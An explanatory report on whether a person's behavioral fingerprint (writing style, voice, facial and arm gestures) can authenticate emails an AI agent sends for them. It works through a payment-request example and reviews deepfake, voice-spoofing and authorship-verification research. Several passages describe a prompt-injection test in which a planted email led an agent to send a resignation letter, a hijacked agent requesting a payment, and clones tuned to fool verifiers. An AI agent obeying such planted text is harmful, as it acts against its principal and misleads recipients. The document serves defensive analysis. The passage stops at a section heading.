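# Can a Person's Behavioral Fingerprint Authenticate What an AI Agent Says and Does for Them?

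## What would a behavioral fingerprint have to prove about an agent's message?

A behavioral fingerprint is a statistical model of one person's habits of speech, movement, writing or choice, which other people or their software use to recognize that person. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for proving identity online, list typing speed, mouse movements and gait among the habits that can be used this way. Writing style might also work. An AI agent is a system that writes messages or takes actions for a person, the principal, with some independence. When the agent chooses the words, the principal's habits may not be in them, so it is unclear what recognizing those habits would prove.

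Take Maria, who runs a small business and lets an agent handle her mailbox. Ben, her accountant at another firm, receives an email in her name asking him to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,800. The email could have any of four histories:

- (a) Maria wrote it herself, and the agent only sent it.
- (b) Her agent wrote it, as she had asked.
- (c) An outsider had a language model imitate her, and sent the result from a lookalike address.
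- (d) Her own agent wrote it, after a hostile incoming email had misled the agent.

Case (b) is already ordinary. In August 2026, TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported that Anthropic's Claude could now write and send Gmail messages for Google Workspace users without asking permission.

Case (c) is a new version of business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses by email as someone whose payment instructions the victim would follow. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025. The FBI tied just over $30 million of that, about 1%, to AI-written emails and cloned voices, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau warned that its AI figures could be too low, and victims who cannot tell that a machine wrote an email will not report that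 it did.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test that demonstrates case (d). Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. In the test, an automated attacker put an email containing such text in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent against this attack, but it does not expect anyone to solve prompt injection fully.

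### Four things "genuinely hers" can mean

NIST's *Glossary* defines authenticity as "the property that data originated from its purported source." This works well enough for a bank statement, but for the email Ben received, it leaves open whether the source is supposed to be Maria or her agent, and whether coming from either of them is reason enough to pay. At least four separate claims could need proof: that Maria composed the email, that her agent produced it, that she authorized the request, and that nobody altered the email on its way to Ben.

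| Case | She composed it | Her agent produced it | She authorized it | Nobody altered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Maria wrote it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Her agent wrote it as she asked | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (c) An outsider's model imitated her | No | No | No | Yes |
| (d) A hostile email misled her agent | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column assumes that the email reached Ben unaltered, which can be true of a fraudulent request as easily as an honest one. This can also be the only claim that is false. If an intruder changes only the bank account number in an email that Maria wrote, the intruder gets the money even though she wrote nearly every word. A model of her style probably wouldn't detect the change, because an account number has no style. Digital signatures are far better at detecting alteration.

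A person can authorize a message without composing it. Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles, which EMCA Wiki summarizes: the animator utters the words, the author selects them, and the principal is the one whose beliefs they express. Larsen (2024) applied these roles to email in *Når ChatGPT tager ordet*. She had three people get ChatGPT to write an email for a made-up situation, then interviewed each of them for about 50 minutes. At first they regarded the email as their own work, done with a tool, but once they imagined sending it, they began to say that the language was not theirs. One of them had approved the whole email and still doubted that the words were their own. Three interviews cannot show how common this feeling is, but they provide users' own accounts of case (b), in which Maria stands behind an email she did not write. A test that rejects everything Maria did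 not compose will reject honest emails of this kind.

Authorization is the claim Ben cares about and the hardest to check. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) argue in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that authenticating an agent, or proving that someone delegated powers to it, may be necessary but is never sufficient to show that a specific request is authorized. In case (d), for example, the agent is Maria's and she allowed it to write to Ben, but she never wanted this invoice paid.

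Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, explain why the difficulty persists by splitting the check in two. The first check gives a yes-or-no answer on whether an action follows the rules (within budget, using only permitted tools). The second can only estimate whether the action does what the user wanted, because nobody has a formal definition of intent to check against. If Maria lets her agent request payments of up to $5,000, the misled agent's $4,800 request passes the first check. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, adds that provenance can establish where an agent came from and how its makers built it, but not whether its behavior at the moment of acting fits the principal's intent.

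So Ben should pay in cases (a) and (b) and refuse in (c) and (d). Grouping the emails by writing style gives a different result. Maria's own email is in her style. Her agent's two emails, one honest and one hijacked, may well share a style because the same software wrote both. The style of the outsider's email depends on how good the imitation is. A fingerprint of Maria's writing is direct evidence of whether she composed the email, but Ben can use it to judge authorization only where authorship and authorization coincide.

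### Maria's check and Ben's check

Maria and Ben both have reason to check the email, with very different evidence.

Maria knows whether she wrote the email, and she can check her agent's records to see whether the agent did. To decide between (b) and (d), she then has to compare the email with what she remembers asking for. But services often log an agent's actions in a way nobody can distinguish from the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login. The paper calls for agents to act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users, and for each log entry to identify the person and the agent separately. Until services do that, Maria may not be able to tell (a) from (b) by checking the log, and she has to rely on memory.

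Relying on her memory also has problems. If she told the agent to "settle anything outstanding," she may honestly not know whether that included this invoice. Bhatia and Neuman caution that the feedback people give afterward depends heavily on how things turned out.

Ben has the message and his past correspondence with Maria, but he never saw her instruction. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) says that someone in his position should be able to verify that he is dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it permission for the action. Ordinary email lets him verify none of this. Even if he could verify all three, the hijacked email in case (d) would still pass these checks, provided Maria's permission was broad enough.

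Maria's agent could attach its own estimate to the request, such as a 92% chance that it matches her wishes. Bhatia and Neuman argue that such a number loses its meaning when it passes from one company to another, because the conversation and reasoning behind it are not sent along. Ben could trust the number blindly, try to work it out again without having seen Maria's instruction, or ask for the underlying conversation, which would expose her private exchanges to another firm. In their view, a bare score is worse than none if the recipient naively trusts it. They have no experiment to support this, but the argument fits Ben's situation closely, since an agent that has been misled might well be confident.

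Ben can also call Maria, and for $4,800 he probably should. A fingerprint would help him where calling about every message is impractical, and he already has old correspondence from which to build a model of her writing. Maria gains less from such a model because she can tell without software whether she wrote an email. A model of her usual payments might be more useful to her.

### From a sample to a yes or no

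Suppose Ben's firm installs software as the verifier, the system that tests whether an email comes from the claimed source. In the first step, enrollment, the software collects emails that Maria certainly wrote and condenses them into a reference, such as the average frequency of each word and phrase. It then gives each new email a score that measures how close the email is to the reference. Nobody writes exactly the same way twice, so the firm has to choose a threshold, and the software passes any email that scores at or above it.

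The amount of enrolled material strongly affects accuracy. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, tried to recognize 1,034 people from the short requests they had typed to ChatGPT. A system based on word frequencies picked the right person 38.7% of the time with five requests enrolled per person and 62.3% of the time with twenty.

This example uses invented numbers to explain the standard measures of error. The firm tests its software on another 100 emails by Maria and 1,000 by other people.

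- The false accept rate is the share of impostor samples that the verifier passes. At a threshold of 0.70 it passes 30 of the 1,000 emails by others, or 3%.
- The false reject rate is the share of genuine samples that it refuses. At the same threshold it refuses 8 of Maria's 100, or 8%.
- The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 lets in 50 of the 1,000 and refuses 5 of the 100, so the equal error rate is 5%.
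- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine sample scores higher than a randomly chosen impostor sample, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If Maria's email scores higher in 99 of every 100 such pairs, the AUC is 0.99.
- The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claimed person produced it than if someone else did. If 7% of Maria's emails score between 0.80 and 0.85, and 0.5% of the others do, then a score in that band has a likelihood ratio of 14.

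All five depend on which emails the tester counts as genuine, which in turn depends on which of the four claims is being tested. Suppose Maria's agent writes an email at her request. Passing it is a false accept if the claim is that she composed it, while refusing it is a false reject if the claim is that she authorized it. An error rate for an agent's messages therefore means little unless the tester specifies the claim.

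Ben's question, "is this Maria?", is a verification question because the email comes with a claimed name, which the verifier accepts or refuses. To answer an identification question, "who is this?", a system looks for the best match among many people. A system can do fairly well at identification and poorly at verification. In their main test, Patel and colleagues enrolled about 830 people at a time, and the word-frequency system named the right one for 63.0% of requests, where guessing would succeed about once in 800 tries. For verification, the same system had an equal error rate of 38.1% and an AUC of 0.623. It can name the right person whenever that person's score is the highest on the list, even if the score is low. Verification needs one threshold that separates genuine samples from strangers' samples for everybody.

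Ben should not take the 38.1% as his own error rate, though, because the researchers scored each stranger by the closest match with any enrolled person. That gave each stranger hundreds of chances to resemble somebody. An outsider posing as Maria has to resemble Maria, so a one-to-one test would probably give a lower figure. The 63.0% makes the system look better than it would in case (c), because the right answer was always on the list and the outsider in case (c) would not be.

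NIST requires a biometric login system to match impostors no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and recommends that it recognize more than 95% of genuine attempts. When Patel and colleagues set their threshold to accept one stranger in 10,000, the word-frequency system recognized 2.3% of genuine requests. Their test was harsher and their samples were very short (half had fewer than about 100 characters), but the result is far below NIST's recommendation.

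Even NIST's limit covers only zero-effort impostors, people who present their own features without trying to copy anyone. NIST says never to accept a biometric by itself, partly because the false match rate does not account for active impersonation, which is what happens in case (c). If Ben's software has a 3% false accept rate against other clients' emails, he still knows very little about how it would perform against a model told to write like Maria.

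A secret key works because its holder never reveals it. Ben can check a signature Maria made with her key without learning how to make one himself. But every email Maria sends shows her habits, so anyone with enough of her emails can study those habits and try to copy them.

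## How are people recognized from their voice and gestures, and how often does this fail?

Voice and video contain far more of a person's habits than a short email does. Researchers have used this mainly to detect deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio of real people. In many deepfakes, another person, called the driver, supplies the movements or speech that animate the synthetic face or voice. A driver animating Maria's face probably still moves in his own way, and a model of her habits could detect the difference.

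*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019) modeled the facial expressions and head movements typical of individual politicians. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. The method needed hours of video of each person, which is much harder to find for an accountant's client than for a president.

### The Zelenskyy model

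In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fake video showed President Zelenskyy surrendering. In response, *Protecting President Zelenskyy Against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) extended the 2019 method from the face to the arms.

The researchers collected 506 minutes of authentic video from four settings: public addresses, press briefings, a bunker, and interviews in an armchair. In every frame, software took 20 measurements of the face and head. Sixteen give the strength of particular muscle movements, such as raising the inner brow or pulling up the corner of the lip. The other four are head rotation in two directions and the width and opening of the mouth. The software also measured the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists, which gave 12 arm measurements. It scaled these to the size of the speaker's head so that his distance from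 the camera would not affect them.

The model is based on how the positions change together, not on the positions themselves. For each ten-second clip, it calculates the correlation between every pair of measurements, a number from -1 to 1 that is high when the two rise and fall together. With 32 measurements there are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, so each clip becomes a list of 496 numbers.

Boháček and Farid then trained a one-class classifier, which learns only from authentic examples, on the lists from real Zelenskyy clips. The classifier draws a boundary around those lists and rejects any new clip whose list falls outside it. This suits the problem well because nobody can collect examples of fakes that do not exist yet.

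They tested models that used the face measurements, the arm measurements, or both, and compared them with the best general-purpose detector from a 2019–2020 deepfake detection contest. The table shows the percentage of clips each model classified correctly.

| Model | Other world leaders rejected | Other speakers rejected | Real Zelenskyy passed | Lip-sync fakes rejected | Surrender video rejected |
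|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 91.7 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 17.4 | 83.9 |
| Gesture only | 77.4 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 12.1 | 33.3 |
| Face and gesture | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 100.0 |
| General detector | 73.1 | 84.5 | 93.5 | 13.3 | 1.7 |

The combined model had a false accept rate of 5.1% on lip-sync fakes and a false reject rate of 2.9%. These rates are per clip. A real five-minute speech contains 30 clips end to end, and the model would reject about one of them on average.

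### How solid is the 94.9%?

The lip-sync column comes from three commissioned videos totaling two minutes. The last column comes from one minute of a single video, which was so crude that people quickly recognized it as fake. The remaining 107 minutes of test material show 34 real people, seven of them politicians, who stand in for drivers. The two scores of 100% therefore show that the model can tell Zelenskyy from these 34 people. They apply to deepfakes only to the extent that the software carries over the driver's own movements.

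It is also odd that adding gesture to the face model raised the rejection rate for lip-sync fakes from 17.4% to 94.9%. A lip-sync fake changes the mouth in real footage to fit new audio, so Zelenskyy's arm movements would be his own. That explains why gesture alone rejected only 12.1% of these clips, compared with 5% of real ones.

One possible reason is that only the combined model includes correlations between face and arm measurements, which make up 240 of its 496. If Zelenskyy's mouth normally moves in time with his hands, a lip-sync fake would disrupt that timing. Yet the correlations that identified him best were between nodding and the height of his elbows and wrists, which a lip-sync fake doesn't change. There were also only three videos, so the result could come from something peculiar to that footage.

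Boháček and Farid also set the thresholds differently, so that the face model and the gesture model each passed 95% of real training clips and the combined model passed 99%. This probably explains why the combined model passed more real clips in the test. It cannot explain why that model also rejected more fakes, because a more lenient threshold should let more of them through.

A more serious problem is that most test clips probably overlapped with training clips. The researchers say each ten-second clip overlaps the next by five seconds, which would give about 6,000 clips, but they report 157,752, or about five for every second of video. At that rate, neighboring clips share about 9.8 of their 10 seconds. The researchers trained the model on a random 80% of the clips and tested it on the rest, so about 96% of the test clips would have had an immediate neighbor in training. The 97.1% pass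 rate therefore probably measures, in large part, how well the model recognizes near-copies of its training clips. It would likely reject more real clips from a speech given on a new day.

Habits also depend on the setting. Boháček and Farid caution that a leader may be more formal in a public address than in an unscripted interview, and that mannerisms learned in one context may not carry over to another. Their training material included all four settings, so they did not test how well the model works in a new one. They could have done this by, for example, leaving the bunker videos out of training and then testing on them.

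### Matching movements to words

In *Watch Those Words* (2021), Agarwal, Hu and colleagues tried to detect lip-sync fakes by checking whether a person's movements fit the words being spoken. They noticed that Obama moved his head in a characteristic way each time he said "Hi," and that Donald Trump rounded his lips and then pressed them together when he said "tremendous."

Their software transcribes the speech and finds the start and end of each word. Over that interval, it records the range of each of 25 face and head measurements, from lowest to highest value. Each person has about 800 classifiers, one per word, which score from 0 to 1 how well the movement fits that person saying that word. The score for a whole clip is the geometric mean of the word scores, so a few very low ones pull it down sharply.

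Unlike the Zelenskyy model, these classifiers were trained on fakes as well as real video. The training fakes were real videos with the wrong audio and lip-sync fakes made with a program called Wav2Lip. Impersonators, face swaps (where software puts one person's face on another's video) and lip-sync fakes from the internet appeared only in the test. The table gives the AUC on ten-second clips, averaged over the four politicians and two talk-show hosts tested.

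| Method | Wrong audio | Wav2Lip | Impersonator | Face swap | Lip-sync from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 world-leaders model | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| LipForensics, a general detector | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Word-by-word model | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The 2019 model does fairly well when the movements belong to someone else, but little better than guessing when most of them are genuine. The extreme case is a real video with the wrong audio, where every movement is authentic and only the message is false, as in Maria's own email with a changed account number. LipForensics detects unnatural lip movements in anybody, so it catches Wav2Lip fakes but not impersonators, whose lip movements are natural.

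The word-by-word model worked best for Obama, with an average AUC of 0.97, and worst for the talk-show host Conan O'Brien, with 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this partly to Obama's formal weekly addresses, in which he moved more consistently. They also found that about 1.3 hours of real video per person worked nearly as well as several hours, though even that is a lot to ask of Maria.

In *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior*, Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues (2020) trained one network on video of 5,994 people to produce a list of numbers describing how someone moves over four seconds. Adding a new person requires only some reference clips, not a separate model. The software finds whose face and whose movements the video most resembles, and labels it fake if they are different people. Averaged over five collections of video, it classified 96.5% of real clips and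 91.8% of fakes correctly, but on the hardest collection it caught only 71.7% of the fakes. The method works only for face swaps, because in a lip-sync fake the face and movements match the same person.

People seem to notice these habits too, though not very reliably. In *Study of detecting behavioral signatures within DeepFake videos*, Miao, Kang and colleagues (2022) showed synthetic videos of Trump to 122 viewers who knew how he talks. His face and voice stayed the same, but some videos used head and face movements from other celebrities. About 60% of viewers found the version with his own movements more natural, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Viewers also preferred it to versions that used his movements from a different speech. That supports the idea of matching movement to words, since both sets of movements were his.

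### From a recording to a likelihood ratio

In forensic speaker comparison, an examiner compares a recording of an unknown speaker, such as a threatening voicemail, with a recording of a known person. The examiner assesses how strongly the recordings support the claim that the same person is speaking in both.

Software typically removes the silences from a recording and measures the sound's energy in each frequency band many times a second. A neural network condenses these measurements into a speaker embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers. Its developers train it on many recordings of many people until recordings of the same person produce similar lists, whatever the person says. Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, trained theirs on YouTube speech from 111,284 people.

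The embeddings were compared by cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A score of 0.62 is hard to interpret until calibration converts it into a likelihood ratio. The examiner scores many pairs of recordings whose speakers are known and compares how often same-speaker and different-speaker pairs score around 0.62. Software usually applies the same principle by fitting a smooth curve to the scores instead of counting them in bands.

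The known pairs used for calibration have to resemble the recordings in the case. A score of 0.62 between two clean recordings in English is different evidence from 0.62 between a phone call in Arabic and a video clip in French. For this reason, Cumani, Silnova and colleagues worked on calibration that takes the recording conditions into account in *Analysis of the ABC Classification Backends for NIST SRE24* (2025). If an examiner calibrates on clean speech and applies the result to a bad phone line, the likelihood ratio can be badly wrong even though the software works as intended.

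### Error rates on real voices

NIST has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996. Eleven teams took part in the 2024 round, which Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. It was a hard test. According to Barahona and colleagues, it used Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English, and often compared a phone call with the soundtrack of a video. Enrollment samples lasted 10 to 60 seconds, and test samples could be as short as about five seconds.

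Barahona and colleagues' best single system had an equal error rate of 6.47%. When the team trained only on data that NIST supplied, which was mostly telephone speech, their best result was 10.18%.

Error rates are much lower on easier recordings. One publicly available model had an equal error rate of 0.76% on a standard test built from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from YouTube videos, and 8.06%, about ten times as high, on NIST's 2024 test. A vendor could truthfully advertise the lower figure, but Ben would learn little from it about how well the software would recognize Maria when she calls from a car.

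The two tests differ in several ways, so the whole increase can't be attributed to any one of them. The phone channel explains part of it, because telephone audio carries only the lower half of the frequencies in the YouTube recordings and compression distorts it. *NIST SRE CTS Superset* (2021) reports a 4.74% error rate for a basic system on a telephone-only test from 2020. A system tuned for the phone also loses accuracy on other recordings. Barahona and colleagues' telephone model had an error rate of 2.42% on the easier VoxCeleb test, which fell to 1.65% when they also trained it on full-quality audio. The added training did not hurt its results on NIST's test.

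Greenberg and colleagues found that enrolling speakers with three 10-second recordings instead of three 60-second ones made little difference overall, and some systems did better with the shorter recordings. Short test samples are a separate problem, since five seconds of speech may contain only a dozen words. Barahona and colleagues added noise and room echo to some of their training speech to prepare for bad recordings, but they did not report separate error rates for noisy calls.

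Greenberg and colleagues also found that combining voice with video of the speaker reduced errors significantly. Error rates of several percent are still far above NIST's limit for biometric logins, which is one false match in 10,000. The tests that produced these rates all used strangers speaking in their own voices.

### Cloned voices

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) explains that voice cloning software typically computes an embedding that captures a speaker's timbre, rhythm and accent, then generates new speech to match it. Speaker verification systems measure similar features, so a good clone should score well with these systems.

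*Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification with Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports a verifier with an equal error rate of 1.64% against ordinary strangers and 30.75% against spoofed voices. To limit accepted spoofed voices to 30.75%, the operator would have to refuse 30.75% of genuine speakers too. At the threshold set for ordinary strangers, which refuses only 1.64% of genuine speakers, even more spoofed voices would pass.

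The usual remedy is to add a spoof detector, which checks for signs that software produced the voice, regardless of whose voice it is. At first this seemed to solve the problem. The best combined system in *SASV 2022* (2022), a competition for such systems, had an equal error rate of 0.13%.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024) then made the task harder. Earlier editions of the challenge used recordings of about 100 speakers in an echo-free room. The new one used recordings people made on many kinds of devices, with 737 speakers in the final test. Contributors cloned these voices, tested the clones on stand-in verifiers and detectors, and adjusted them to work better. For some attacks, they added filters designed to fool either the verifiers or the detectors.

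A standard verifier had an equal error rate of 5% on real voices and did much worse against cloned voices. Two detectors that had performed well in earlier challenges had error rates above 29%. The best team's error rate was 8.61% with the supplied training data and 2.59% when the rules allowed outside data and large pretrained speech models.

But the entry with the 2.59% equal error rate was poorly calibrated. The organizers had set a threshold in advance, based on how common and how harmful they assumed fakes would be. It was about -0.64, on a scale where each score should be the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This team's scores ran from 0 to 1, all above the threshold, so a bank that used that threshold would have let in every fake. The detector could rank recordings very well, and rescaling its scores would have fixed the problem. This kind of fault doesn't affect the equal error rate,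 because the tester picks the threshold after seeing the answers.

More recent detectors still perform unevenly. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.60% on the same test, ranging from 0.48% to 7.74% by type of attack. The two extremes come from XTTS and YourTTS, ready-made programs that can copy a new voice without further training. On another collection of fakes, the same detector had an error rate of 0.03%. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would perform against whichever program a criminal chooses, particularly one newer than the test.

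Detectors can also reject real people. The models in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) caught nearly every fake in the ASVspoof 5 test, and most of their errors were on authentic speech that had been compressed, sometimes extremely. A later evaluation, also titled *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), found that performance across 53 teams dropped when audio was compressed by neural networks and when attacks were built to fool the detectors. The software may rate Maria's real voice on a bad connection as more artificial than a good clone.

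Ben has more evidence that he is talking to Maria when he places the call. If he calls her on the number he has used for years, the number itself is evidence, and an outsider with a clone of her voice would have to intercept the call to fool him. If someone who sounds like Maria calls him, he must rely mainly on the voice.

Another defense is to measure something that people do not publish. In *Beyond the Voice*, Ineza, Ullah and colleagues (2025) attached three motion sensors to helmet straps around the wearer's mouth and recorded 43 people as they talked. The median equal error rate was 1% or lower, whether people were sitting, walking or climbing stairs. An attacker can find hours of interviews with a public figure but no recordings from such sensors, although he could try to estimate the motion from video. The researchers intend the method for soldiers, air traffic controllers and bankers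 on large deals, and few people would wear a helmet for routine tasks such as approving a $4,800 invoice.

### Is the 2022 forecast still good?

Boháček and Farid predicted that combining face and gesture would remain reliable "for at least a few years." They argued that deepfake developers were concentrating on faces and voices, and that realistic hands would be difficult to synthesize.

More than four years later, much of that argument no longer holds. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, call today's face swaps "nearly flawless." *PIA* (2025) notes that newer generators leave fewer mismatches between speech and facial movement. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* describes a similar decline in visible traces generally, and notes the rise of systems that make video from a text description. These systems generate the whole picture, including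 the arms.

However, realistic hands are not enough to beat the Zelenskyy model, because it tests whether the hands move together with the head and face as his do. A successful fake has to reproduce those correlations. An attacker could try to do this by keeping real footage of his body and changing only the mouth and voice, or by training a generator on the same public videos that Boháček and Farid used. The attacker could also calculate the 496 correlations and adjust the fake until they match, much as the ASVspoof contributors tuned their clones. In their work on words and movements, Agarwal and colleagues conceded that people can adapt almost any detection method to make better fakes.

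The natural test would be to run the 2022 model on many full-body fakes from current generators, some of them trained on Zelenskyy. Norman and Farid's results cannot replace this test, because their detector needs no reference footage of the person. It measures how much the identity of a face seems to fluctuate during a video. It was 96.6% accurate on the kind of face swap it was trained on, but 48.3% accurate, no better than guessing, on an unfamiliar collection. This drop shows that a detector can fail when the software behind the fakes changes. A model of one person's habits should be less vulnerable, since it does not depend on the traces a particular program leaves. Researchers are still pursuing this idea, most recently in *MOTIF* (2026).

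The forecast was reasonable for the fakes of 2022, which mostly copied a face or a mouth and took the rest of the body from another source. But it included no reason to expect that a generator trained on hours of Zelenskyy's speeches would fail to learn how he moves his hands. Until the model performs well against such fakes, a video that passes it is only weak evidence that Zelenskyy is speaking.

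## How reliably does writing identify its author?

Ben has only the words and punctuation of an email to check, without a face or voice. The most noticeable things about Maria's emails may be the least useful to him. Anyone who has read a few could copy her greeting, and her suppliers' names depend on the topic rather than the writer. Linguists who work on disputed texts look instead for habits that people repeat without noticing, whatever the subject. They call Ben's task, checking whether Maria wrote an email, authorship verification. Naming an unknown author, with or without a list of candidates, is called authorship attribution.

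### Counting small words and letter sequences

One method, in use since the 1960s, counts function words, which hold a sentence together but have little meaning of their own, such as "the," "of," "but" and "which." Everyone uses them on every subject, but at different rates. Suppose Maria writes "but" nine times per 1,000 words and "which" twice, while the disputed text uses them four and seven times. The software takes the difference for each word (five in both cases), adds up the differences for hundreds of such words, and accepts the text as Maria's if the total is small enough.

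But most emails are short. At Maria's usual rate, a 150-word email would contain "which" 0.3 times on average, so Ben would learn almost nothing if the word were missing.

Counting character sequences gets more data from the same email. The software slides a window of, say, four characters along the text and counts each sequence, so "of the" yields "of t," "f th" and " the." Nearly every character starts a new sequence, and the counts also reflect spelling, word endings and punctuation.

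But they also reflect the topic. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, point out that "f th" occurs in "of the" but also in "grief therapy." Software that counts it could attribute a text to someone only because that person has written about grief therapy before. Ben has the same problem with invoices, since a fraudster will write about them too.

The Impostors Method, a widely used program of this kind, compares the disputed text with the named person's writing and with texts by other people. It repeats the comparison many times, leaving out a different random set of sequences each time. If the named person wrote the disputed text, their writing should be the closest match nearly every time. But the other people's texts have to be the same kind of writing as the disputed text. In a survey that Nini and colleagues cite, the method decided 92% of cases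 correctly on chat logs when the comparison texts were also chat logs, but only 54%, barely better than guessing, when the comparison texts were business emails or academic articles.

Simple counting methods still work surprisingly well. At a 2022 authorship verification contest, a basic system that compared character sequences beat every entry, though most were more sophisticated.

### LambdaG, with a three-token example

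Nini and colleagues designed LambdaG to measure a person's grammar independently of topic. It first replaces most words that carry the topic with their part of speech. For example, "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N" (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026, *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*).

The software then uses Maria's old emails to estimate how probable each token is, given up to nine tokens before it in the same sentence. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a part-of-speech label. If her emails do not contain a sequence, the software falls back on shorter ones, so an unfamiliar sequence gets a low probability instead of zero. It builds a reference model in the same way from an equal number of sentences by other people.

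Each token in the disputed email then gets a score:

log [ probability of the token in Maria's model ÷ probability of the token in the reference model ]

The score for the whole email is the sum. Here is the calculation, using invented probabilities and base-10 logarithms, for a sentence that begins "Also, could."

| Token | Maria's model | Reference model | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
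| also | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.60 |
| , | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | -0.30 |
| could | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.70 |

The logarithms add up to 1.00, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10 (4 × 0.5 × 5). The comma is evidence against Maria being the author because she usually leaves it out after "also," but the other two tokens outweigh it. In practice, the software draws 30 or 100 random samples of other people's sentences and averages the logarithms, since a single sample might be unusual. An examiner can see which tokens contributed most, which is hard to do when a method uses thousands of character counts.

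But the sum is usually far too large, because it treats every token as independent evidence. If "Also, could" opens four sentences in the email, the score reaches 4 and the likelihood ratio reaches 10,000, though the fourth adds little to what Ben learned from the first. Barlow and colleagues found many raw scores between 50 and 100, and one above 3,300. Taken literally, a score of 50 means a likelihood ratio of 1 followed by 50 zeros.

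An impersonator can exploit this by overdoing one of the author's habits. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, and he used even more. Barlow and colleagues warn that this might work on LambdaG, because each semicolon would raise the score. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) explains that it did not fool the linguists in the case, who noticed that Debbie's semicolons had a different role in the sentence from Jamie's.

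The usual remedy is calibration, which for writing requires many pairs of texts that have known authors and resemble those in the case, and few accounting firms have them. Barlow and colleagues tested a shortcut that multiplies the raw score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the disputed text. If 30 of 100 tokens in that text occur only once, a raw score of 4 becomes 1.2, and the likelihood ratio falls from 10,000 to about 16.

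The shortcut did better than ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests. Ordinary calibration sometimes gave misleading results when it had only 40 or 60 pairs to learn from. The researchers cannot yet explain mathematically why the shortcut works so well, and they tested it only on English.

### Style embeddings and the 2,144 reviewers

A style embedding represents a person's writing style as a speaker embedding represents their voice. LUAR, a prominent example, is a neural network trained on millions of Reddit posts to give texts by the same author similar lists of numbers. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023) describes an ideal in which two texts by the same author have a cosine similarity of 1 and two texts by different authors have a similarity of 0. Programs often report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity,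 so a small distance means similar writing. The trained network can process anyone's text, so Ben's firm would not have to retrain it for Maria.

This procedure does not restrict the network to style. If someone always writes about cycling, words about cycling will help the network recognize that person. Developers try to prevent this by training on a diverse set of authors, but *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) cautions that it may be impossible to separate style from topic completely. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) reports that distances between authors in a version of LUAR correlate with differences in topic, but more strongly with differences in style.

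Gupta and Ishihara (2026) needed a reliable measure of style to study imitation in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, so they first tested six embedding programs on human writing. They drew two Amazon reviews, each about 700 words long, by each of 2,144 reviewers. They compared these 2,144 same-author pairs with an equal number of different-author pairs, and repeated the test ten times with new draws.

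The best program, a version of LUAR, had an average AUC of 0.961. The mean distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs. A verifier would separate the two groups best by accepting pairs with a distance below 0.265. This threshold applies only to this program, and the best threshold for another of the six was 0.121.

The two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. If the distances in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the published figures imply an equal error rate of about 11%.

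This test mostly separates style from topic, because no reviewer had two reviews in the same product category, though a reviewer could still mention the same dog or job every time. In other respects it was easier than Ben's task, because the texts were long and came from one website, and the strangers were not trying to imitate anyone.

### How much depends on topic and length

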